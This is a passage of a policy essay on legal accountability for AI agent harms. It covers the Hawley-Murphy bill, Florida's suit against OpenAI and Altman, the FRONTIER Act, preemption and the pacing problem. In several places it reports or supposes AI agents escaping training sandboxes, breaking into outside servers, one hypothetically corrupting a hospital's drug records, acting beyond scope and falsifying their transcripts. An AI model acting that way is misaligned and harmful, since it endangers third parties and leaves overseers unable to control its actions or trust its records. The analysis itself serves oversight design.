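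Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim ignorance, and that after a second, third or fourth, a company must be acting at least knowingly. His argument is persuasive about recklessness, since a developer that has seen agents escape knows that the next run carries the same risk. It is less persuasive about knowledge, because current law is mostly concerned with whether a developer knows that its agents are breaking into a server at the time, rather than whether it knows that agents sometimes do this.

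### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would fill part of this gap and would put separate duties on operators and developers. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley had outlined it in a newspaper article and at a Senate hearing, where he argued that people who make a product recklessly should pay when it crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank.

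As MeriTalk summarises the bill, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would cover an operator that knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. "Knowingly" seems to require little here, since nearly every company that runs an agent knows it is doing so. Most of the dispute would therefore be about "recklessly". An agent cannot consciously disregard a risk in the criminal-law sense, so a court would have to decide whose recklessness counts. Hawley's own description is clearer, because he wrote that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". On that reading, a bank that gave an agent unrestricted network access after several warnings might be guilty, while a bank that had tested and confined the agent would not.

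A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. "Had reason to know" is an objective standard, so it covers a developer that never tested its agent if a sensible developer in its position would have realised what the agent could do. This stops developers from avoiding liability by choosing not to find out.

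Frontier developers could hardly deny knowledge, since they test their models for this ability, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym. A prosecution would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which a jury would have to judge with few agreed standards. Critics could fairly object to imprisoning someone for what amounts to carelessness. Congress could answer them by keeping "had reason to know" for civil claims and requiring actual knowledge or recklessness for a crime.

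The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general ask a court to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This power might be more useful than the criminal penalties, because a prosecutor could seek an order before the next attack.

### Whether the bill reaches executives

Murphy said the bill would force the heads of large AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The duties MeriTalk describes only partly support this claim, because they fall on operators and developers, which in practice are nearly always companies. Hawley wrote that he wanted to make "the corporations liable". Dickinson Wright likewise describes liability for the people who build agents and the businesses that run them, but identifies no separate duty for chief executives.

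Prosecutors could still charge an executive who personally committed the offence, conspired to commit it or deliberately helped others to commit it. But the chief executive of a large laboratory seldom starts a training run personally, and liability for helping with a crime usually requires intent. A court might extend the officer doctrine to the new offence, though it would be reluctant if the offence requires a particular state of mind and carries a long sentence.

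Congress could make Murphy's claim true by adding a clause that covered any officer who had the authority to require reasonable safeguards, knew of the risk or consciously disregarded it, and failed to act. The Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, already includes responsible corporate officers among the people subject to its criminal penalties.

The bill could also expose the wrong people to prosecution. A small business that runs a commercial agent is an operator, and Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift financial liability between companies but not criminal guilt. A careful prosecutor would still have to distinguish a customer who ignored warnings from one who could not have discovered the danger.

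### Its chances in this Congress

The bill will almost certainly not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. According to Krishnan, the subcommittee hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on next steps, and in November Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen if the bill passed.

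Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. At the hearing, other Republicans emphasised competition with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) predicted that no such proposal would advance so late in this Congress. RedState is a conservative opinion site that opposes the bill, but the little time left in this Congress supports its prediction. The most plausible route would be to attach the text to a large spending or defence bill that Congress had to pass, and there is no public sign of that.

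### Florida's claim against Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June and is trying to hold an AI executive personally liable under existing laws. According to International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, no state had previously sued the company and its leadership personally over product design and safety. The suit is civil, so Altman cannot go to prison if he loses. Florida's attorney general opened a separate criminal investigation in April.

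The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and deployment, and that he chose which features went into production. It accuses him of "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life". The suit contains ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the Florida State University shooting, one of the crimes the state relies on.

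The allegation that Altman was in charge would matter under a rule like the one in Park, but American courts do not usually make chief executives pay for a company's wrongs merely because they run it. The allegation that he personally approved particular features is more promising, because officers can be liable for wrongs in which they take part. To show which features he approved and what he knew about their dangers at the time, Florida will need meeting notes, messages or witnesses, not just general accounts of his character and management style.

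So far the courts have decided only which court should hear the case. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court, ruling that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026; Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida has since requested an injunction that would bind both Altman and the company (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). If the judge granted it and Altman disobeyed, the court could punish him personally for contempt. By early December the press had reported no ruling on the injunction or on whether Altman is liable.

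### Operational agency

Whichever law applies, somebody has to connect a system's behaviour to a human decision. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for doing this without treating the AI as a person. A court would examine three features of the system after the harm, each as a stand-in for something it would normally look for in a human being:

- Goal-directedness stands in for intent. An investigator would ask what the system was pursuing and who gave it that goal.
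- Predictive processing stands in for foresight. The question is whether the system could anticipate the harmful result.
- Safety architecture stands in for the standard of care, so the investigator would look at which safeguards existed and who chose them.

The investigator then draws a graph showing how the people, companies and AI systems involved influenced one another, and uses it to divide responsibility among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several helpers, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was too general to show that the user intended to infringe copyright. The investigator would use the graph to trace the copying back to the people who let the agent create helpers, gave those helpers access and decided whether to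 limit what they could collect.

This is a sensible way to organise an investigation, but the three kinds of evidence are not equally strong. Safeguards are the best guide to human fault because people chose them. The system's foresight is much weaker evidence, because no manager could have learned from unread transcripts that the July agents knew they were out of scope. A court that treated the agents' apparent knowledge as a manager's own would convict people for knowledge they never had. Investigators would also need to check the transcripts against network logs, because agents can falsify the transcripts.

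Mukherjee and Chang demonstrate their method on five kinds of dispute, including a self-driving car collision and price-fixing by algorithms, but it has not yet been shown to work in contested litigation. For now it seems more useful for finding the right defendant than for proving that defendant's guilt.

### One incident under four devices

Suppose an AI developer starts a training run on a Friday evening. At 9 pm a monitor warns that an agent is sending traffic to outside servers. The engineer on duty cannot stop the run, so she messages the head of training, who can. He replies that the run should continue because restarting it would cost $2 million. At 1 am the agent breaks into a hospital's network and corrupts its drug records, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away for two days.

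The company's security director had written responsibility for isolating training runs from the internet but had not tested the isolation since spring. Six weeks before the attack, the chief executive had certified that all runs were isolated, because the security director had told her so. This example assumes that the law contains an AI version of each legal device.

| Device | Person it would most likely reach | Evidence needed | Best defence |
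|---|---|---|---|
| Officer doctrine | The chief executive | Proof of the break-in, and records showing that she had authority over isolation and monitoring | Even great care could not have prevented the attack |
| Certification | The chief executive | Her signed statement, proof that it was false, and a message or briefing showing that she knew | She honestly believed the security director |
| Senior Managers Regime | The security director | The written statement of responsibilities, the history of isolation tests, and what comparable companies do | The company refused to pay for more tests |
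| Recklessness | The head of training | The alert, a log showing that he read it, his reply, and what he knew about earlier attacks | He sincerely thought it was a false alarm |

On these facts, the certification case would probably fail, because the chief executive did not know that her statement was false. The officer doctrine could still make her liable, and prosecutors might also use it against her two subordinates. The security director would struggle to defend months without a test. The engineer on duty would not be liable under any of the four, which is right, because she reported the danger and could do nothing else.

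The case against the head of training depends on how he saw the risk. Suppose he thought there was a 10 percent chance that the alert was real and that a real attack would do $50 million of damage to strangers. He was then accepting an expected loss of

0.1 × $50 million = $5 million

for other people to save his employer $2 million. Courts do not decide recklessness by arithmetic alone, but it would be difficult to call that risk justified. If he honestly put the chance at one in 1,000, the expected loss was only $50,000, and his decision looks like a mistake. The log of what he read that night, and of what he had learned from earlier incidents, would therefore largely decide whether he was a criminal.

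Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the engineer had telephoned him instead of sending a message, prosecutors might have had only her word against his. If he had been asleep, he would not have consciously ignored anything, so prosecutors could not have proved recklessness unless he had made himself unreachable to avoid being warned. The company would then have had nobody awake who could stop the run, and the security director or the chief executive should have to explain why.

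Operational agency would help an investigator find all three managers, because the graph would link the agent to its internet access, the missing isolation test and the decision to continue. The Hawley-Murphy bill would make the company an obvious defendant as both developer and operator. Whether the bill would also reach the head of training is much less clear, even though he made the worst decision.

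### What a workable rule needs

The officer doctrine assigns responsibility only after the harm, when everybody has a reason to play down their own authority. A workable rule should therefore require the developer to name someone beforehand. Before starting a high-risk run, the developer could give a regulator the name of the executive responsible for it, and of a deputy for each period when that executive is off duty. The British practice of mapping responsibilities would help ensure that no run was left without a responsible manager.

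Naming a responsible person does little good unless that person can stop the system. In the example, the security director was responsible on paper, but the engineer received the alert and the head of training controlled the switch. One person should hold the responsibility, receive the alerts and control the switch. That person needs written authority to stop a run without asking anyone, a technical means of doing so within minutes, and protection from dismissal or lost pay if the alarm proves false.

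The rule also needs records of what the named person knew. Severe alerts should go to them automatically, and the system should log when they opened each one, what they decided and why. An outside body should keep a copy of the log that neither the agents nor the managers can alter. These records would help convict reckless executives, but they would also protect careful ones, who could prove that they had stopped a run or made a reasonable judgement. That protection may make people more willing to take the post.

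Failure to take reasonable steps could then lead to a fine or a ban, as in British finance, with prison reserved for people who acted recklessly or knowingly. That seems preferable to Park's stricter rule, because the evidence that a stricter rule deters more is weak and few people have the skills to supervise frontier agents. The chief executive should separately certify that the named person has the necessary authority, staff and equipment. This claim is narrow and factual enough for her to check before signing, so ignorance would be a poor excuse.

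A company might still file no name, or name somebody who had already left. The law could treat the chief executive as the named person whenever the register contained no valid entry. She would then have a personal reason to keep the entry up to date.

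## Dividing authority and checking the overseers

A regulator that can approve executives, license auditors and halt training runs may misuse its power over AI companies or fail to use it. Dividing authority lets somebody outside the regulator notice and respond. Americans are now arguing over how to divide authority over frontier AI, and much of the argument concerns the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, and how far it should displace state law.

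### How overseers fail

In regulatory capture, a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery. America's aviation regulator relied on Boeing employees for much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and one of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI regulator would probably be more vulnerable to capture, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them.

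Politicians can also direct a regulator for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting a company that supports them. And a regulator with strong powers may abuse them. For example, if it can halt a company's main product, it could threaten to do so because officials dislike what the company's chatbot says about the president.

| How the overseer fails | Example | Checks that suit it |
|---|---|---|
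| It depends on the industry | Inspectors accept a developer's test results because they cannot repeat the tests | Open appointments, a waiting period before officials take industry jobs, a rival regulator |
| Politicians direct it | A minister ends an investigation of a friendly company | Fixed terms of office, legislative inquiry, a free press |
| It gains too much power | An official halts a model to punish its developer for criticism | Courts, orders that expire, legislative inquiry |

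All of these checks need information. A judge, committee or reporter can do nothing about an investigation that an agency has quietly dropped.

### The chip export records

A dispute over the US Commerce Department, which licenses exports of advanced AI chips, shows how the press and a legislature can supply that information. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the chipmaker sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating one Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

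On 7 November 2026 the newspaper reported that some of the Chinese companies Commerce had approved had ties to blacklisted firms or to military suppliers. Twelve days later Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies.

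The timing does not prove that publicity caused the listing, and nobody has established that Nvidia's lawyers improperly influenced the investigation. But outsiders could finally examine the department's decisions, partly because a member of the president's party released the records. The FRONTIER Act would give the same department authority over frontier AI developers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

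Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill sets three tiers of duties, each adding to the one before. Companies count revenue and spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
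| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; commission a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed organisation that assesses its safety at least every six months |

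A developer must exceed both figures, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer kept the promises in its framework. The six-monthly assessment also evaluates whether those promises are good enough, a check that the Illinois audit duty does not clearly require. But the standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even if the risk falls on people who get none of the benefits.

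Assessors would have to prove their independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would still choose its assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. Assessors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The threat of losing their licence would therefore have to keep them honest, which would work only if the Under Secretary were willing to revoke it.

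The bill's incident rules improve on California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had reason to believe one had occurred, and theft of model weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. However, the bill does not define "loss of control" or require a developer to warn the victim.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is slightly too strong, since any member of the public could report a safety incident confidentially. But the bill would not protect employees from being fired for doing so.

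### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and serves a provisional order on the developer. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
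2. Within 10 days, the developer may ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

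Each order must also describe any correction that would remove the danger. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs others to, could go to prison for up to ten years, so an executive who told staff to keep a run going would risk imprisonment as well as the company's money.

Expiry dates and the duty to send Congress each order within three days are good protections against abuse. Court review is weaker. Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer could therefore spend 45 days under an order reviewed only at a hearing before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chose. At the $10 million a day assumed in the earlier example, that would cost $450 million. A judge could instead review the evidence within a week while the halt stayed in force.

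The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research group, criticises an earlier federal action against an AI company as an ad hoc response that gave the company no due process. Having only one lawful procedure would make such ad hoc responses harder.

The Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue or refuse an order without the Under Secretary's agreement. A president who wanted to spare a favoured company or hurt a critic would therefore need to persuade only one person. The Under Secretary would be harder to ignore if the post had a fixed term and required Senate confirmation, and if the Secretary had to publish the Under Secretary's technical advice.

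### What states could no longer do

Federal law can override state law (preemption). The first version of the bill, a discussion draft from June, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The federal audit and transparency duties would have expired when the ban did unless Congress renewed them.

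The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the statutes the clause targets. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that use AI and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could also receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

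The ban on state incident rules is wider than the federal duty that would replace them. Federal reporting would cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but states could not require the developer of any AI model to report incidents to government. Suppose a company distils a capable model with 9 × 10^24 operations and loses control of it. The company would have no federal duty to report this, and California could require a report only through a general law that did not single out AI developers, such as a data breach law.

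On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that would turn the ban into "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosures when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

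Someone would have to decide whether the state or federal law protects people better. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours, but only about incidents that kill someone. Its deadline is stricter than the federal deadline of 72 hours, but it covers fewer incidents. Comparing the laws rule by rule seems best, so that the developer reports deaths within 24 hours and other reportable incidents within 72. Courts should make the comparison, because the Commerce Department would be judging its own rules if it did so.

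### One national rule or many

Supporters of a single rule argue that conflicting state laws are expensive and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety laws, which cover a handful of developers and have nearly identical definitions in three states.

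The danger provides better arguments for one rule. An attack by an AI agent can cross state borders, and fifty regulators would compete for the same few experts. A developer in an emergency should be able to send one report instead of several.

One argument for many rules is that states can act faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws while Congress was still discussing drafts. States can also try different approaches, so one state's mistake does not affect the whole country. Broadband Breakfast reports that in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it to get state measures struck down in court. State authority also guards against every failure in the table above. If a federal regulator depends on the industry, or a president tells it to ignore violations, a state attorney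 general of the other party can still investigate.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. At a panel on 1 December, Schruers said preemption was not a goal in itself. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but keep state authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. According to Keith, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

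Trahan's floor fits most of these positions if Congress also sets one reporting form and one address for every government that receives reports. Companies would still face stricter rules in some states, and the largest would probably follow the strictest rules everywhere. The added expense would be modest for companies that spend billions on development.

### Federal pressure without a federal law

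The White House has already stopped at least one state bill without preempting any state law. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required the largest frontier developers in Utah to publish safety plans, including child protection plans for popular chatbots that minors could access. It would also have required them to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and allowed whistleblowers to sue. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. The Next Web reported that on 12 February the White House sent the leader of the state senate a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the senate, and Fiefia plans to bring it back.

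A state legislature may listen to the president's advisers, and the letter had no legal force. But nobody could appeal against the letter in the way they could ask a court to review a statute or a regulation.

Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, puts more formal pressure on states. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already preempted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on challenges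 from the Justice Department and xAI.

The FTC is also a check on the laboratories. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. But the vote on the policy statement was 2 to 0. Congress designed the commission to have five members, with no more than three from one party. Commissioners from another party could have published a dissent, which is one of the few ways outsiders can learn what an agency's majority has overlooked.

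### Companies that write rules together

Competitors that agree to delay products or limit output may break antitrust law even if they do it for safety, which is a problem for the signatories of the White House Accord. An exemption would remove that risk. Companies have a good reason to want one, because if all the leading developers paused together, none would lose its lead to a less careful rival.

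Senator Hawley objects to letting companies write rules together under an antitrust exemption. The worry is reasonable, because companies can use safety rules to keep out competitors. Suppose five laboratories agree that every frontier developer needs a safety staff costing $100 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half for a newcomer that takes in $200 million. The five could also agree on weak standards and then tell Congress that the industry had dealt with the problem.

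A narrow antitrust exemption could keep most of the benefit. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government supervises, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. For AI, Congress could protect agreements to share warnings or pause a dangerous kind of training, on the condition that officials attend the meetings, publish the terms and set an end date. Agreements on prices, customers or hiring would stay illegal.

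### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They can investigate much more easily than they can legislate. Committees can issue subpoenas without the president's consent, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A stronger FRONTIER Act would therefore need Republican support.

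Incoming committee leaders have promised to examine AI companies, chip exports and the White House's ties to industry. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some future committee chairs have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. A select committee could investigate one incident from the laboratory to the regulator, even if it fell under several committees' jurisdictions. Several committees are harder for a company to win over than a single one, though each may assume that another is investigating.

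In November members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and brief Congress. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas, so its first account of an incident might come largely from the company responsible. The caucus would be more useful if it could refer unanswered questions to a committee that can demand records.

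### AI as a fourth actor

All these arrangements treat AI as something that companies and governments control. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that this is wrong for some advanced systems. They treat such systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and trace how five kinds of power move among the four: economic, epistemic (influence over what people can know), narrative, authoritative and physical.

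By their practical test, something is an actor if others must plan around what it does, must treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. When fraud-detection software freezes a customer's account, for example, the customer has to respond to the decision. The argument does not depend on AI being conscious or a legal person. States and companies also count as actors without having minds of their own.

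From this they develop a constitutional proposal that borrows from the separation of powers and federalism. It would spread authority across many centres and have the four actors check one another continuously, instead of relying on companies to comply with rules after a problem appears. They limit the argument to liberal democracies with market economies, where institutions that can divide power already exist.

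The constitutional comparison holds only in part. James Madison expected each branch of government to resist the others because its officials would have the means and a personal motive to defend their powers. An AI system has no office to defend, and its developer can retrain it or switch it off. If the AI system were one of the four actors that check the others, its developer might in effect hold two of the positions. The test also gives different answers for different people, since only the bank, and not its customer, can bypass the fraud software.

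Swarms of agents are another difficulty. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude markets from their list of actors because a market has no single source of decisions. If agents from a hundred companies traded and negotiated with one another, they would look more like a market than a company, even though together they might have great power.

The framework is more useful for finding checks that AI removes. Suppose an agency replaces 5,000 caseworkers with one model. Before the change, an official who wanted to deny benefits unlawfully would have needed many of those caseworkers to cooperate, and any of them might have refused or called a reporter. Now the official only needs to change the model's instructions.

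### A government's own use of AI

The FRONTIER Act would do little about that danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so an emergency order could not be based on the risks of such activity. Congress may have had good reasons to keep the Commerce Department out of military decisions. But people often disagree about whether an activity is lawful, and the government's own lawyers usually decide that first, sometimes in secret. A floor for state law would not fill the gap either, because states generally cannot regulate federal agencies.

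Existing checks cover some government uses of AI. A person who loses benefits can ask a court whether the agency gave proper reasons, though Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the law on such reasons assumes a human decision-maker. Congress controls agencies' budgets, and Democrats plan to investigate how agencies use AI surveillance tools. The White House's legislative framework would bar the government from coercing technology providers into altering AI-generated content, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Lawsuits for money are less dependable, because governments are immune from many of them.

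These checks are weakest when people do not know that an AI system affected them, as with secret surveillance. Someone inside the government then has to investigate on their behalf. Congress could require each agency to keep tamper-proof records of the instructions it gives its AI systems, and to give inspectors general and the relevant committees access to all of these records, including classified ones. The inspectors would need fixed terms and their own technical staff, since a president who can dismiss them at will, or an agency that supplies their experts, could keep them from finding anything.

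## Revising the rules as capabilities grow

Developers release new models several times a year, while legislatures can take several years to pass a law. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, a term that *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) takes from the law professor Gary Marchant.

Faster legislation would help less than one might expect. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, they depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His example was an early British royal commission on motor cars, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time the more serious problems became obvious, people had built towns around cars. Collingridge advised choosing options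 that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Some choices about AI are not easy to correct. For example, a developer cannot easily withdraw model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### How much can change in three years

One way to estimate the gap is to look at the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Over any period,

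growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

If the length of the tasks AI models can manage doubles every seven months, a model that can manage one-hour tasks would have a successor three years later that could manage tasks of about 35 hours. If it doubles every four months, the successor could manage 512-hour tasks, or about 13 working weeks. Doug Fiefia, the Utah representative, made a similar point when he objected to a three-year freeze on state AI laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith.

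These lengths are how long the tasks take human experts. METR times experts on each task, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

The measure has several weaknesses as a guide for legislators. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then used. METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took people eight hours or longer. METR added much longer tasks in November, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

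The results also depend heavily on the kind of work. In an earlier note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. In the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, whose staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

Performance in real workplaces looks weaker too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He is probably right about the level of capability, but OpenAI's figure was 23 percent in March, so even this lower measure rose quickly.

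Progress might also speed up. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes most of the increase to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful before the public version was released.

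Task length does not measure risk either. Translating a long novel may take a person months and endanger nobody, while an agent can use a stolen password in seconds. We can use the doubling arithmetic to estimate how quickly the assumptions behind a rule may go out of date, but not how much the danger has increased.

### The EU's timetable

The EU AI Act was an early attempt at a comprehensive law, and its history shows how slow the ordinary process can be.

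| Date | Event | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that includes general-purpose models | 32 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
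| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for the listed high-risk uses, originally due in August 2026 | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 | 87 |

Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the 63 months between the proposal and enforcement on general-purpose models are long enough for nine doublings. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The first date was delayed by 16 months, long enough for four more doublings at the faster rate.

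The delay happened largely because the Act left technical detail to standards bodies, which had not finished their work. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and it took effect eight months later. European legislators can evidently revise the Act quickly when they agree, although this revision gave companies more time.

The United States acted faster, but its rules did not last as long. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT appeared. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above a set size. President Trump repealed it in January 2025, as Hadfield notes, less than 15 months after it was issued. A company that had built a compliance team around the order would have had little use for that team afterwards.

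### Ways to revise rules faster

Legislators have six main ways to avoid reopening a whole statute each time the technology changes. Regulators or companies have used each of them, though mostly outside AI.

| Device | Example | How long it took | What people gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad duty, with details left to an agency | American workplace safety standards | More than seven years per standard, on average | A vote in Congress on each standard |
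| A threshold that an agency may change | American limits on AI chip exports | One year to close a loophole | Certainty about which products are legal |
| A code of practice | The EU's code for general-purpose models | Nine months | Elected control over the details |
| A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date | The temporary American ban on chemical relatives of fentanyl | 39 days to impose, seven years to make permanent | Certainty about whether the ban would last |
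| A mandatory review | The American limit on lead in air | 30 years between changes | Certainty that a limit will stay the same |
| A rule that tightens when a capability appears | Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | In force on the day of release | Public control over the threshold |

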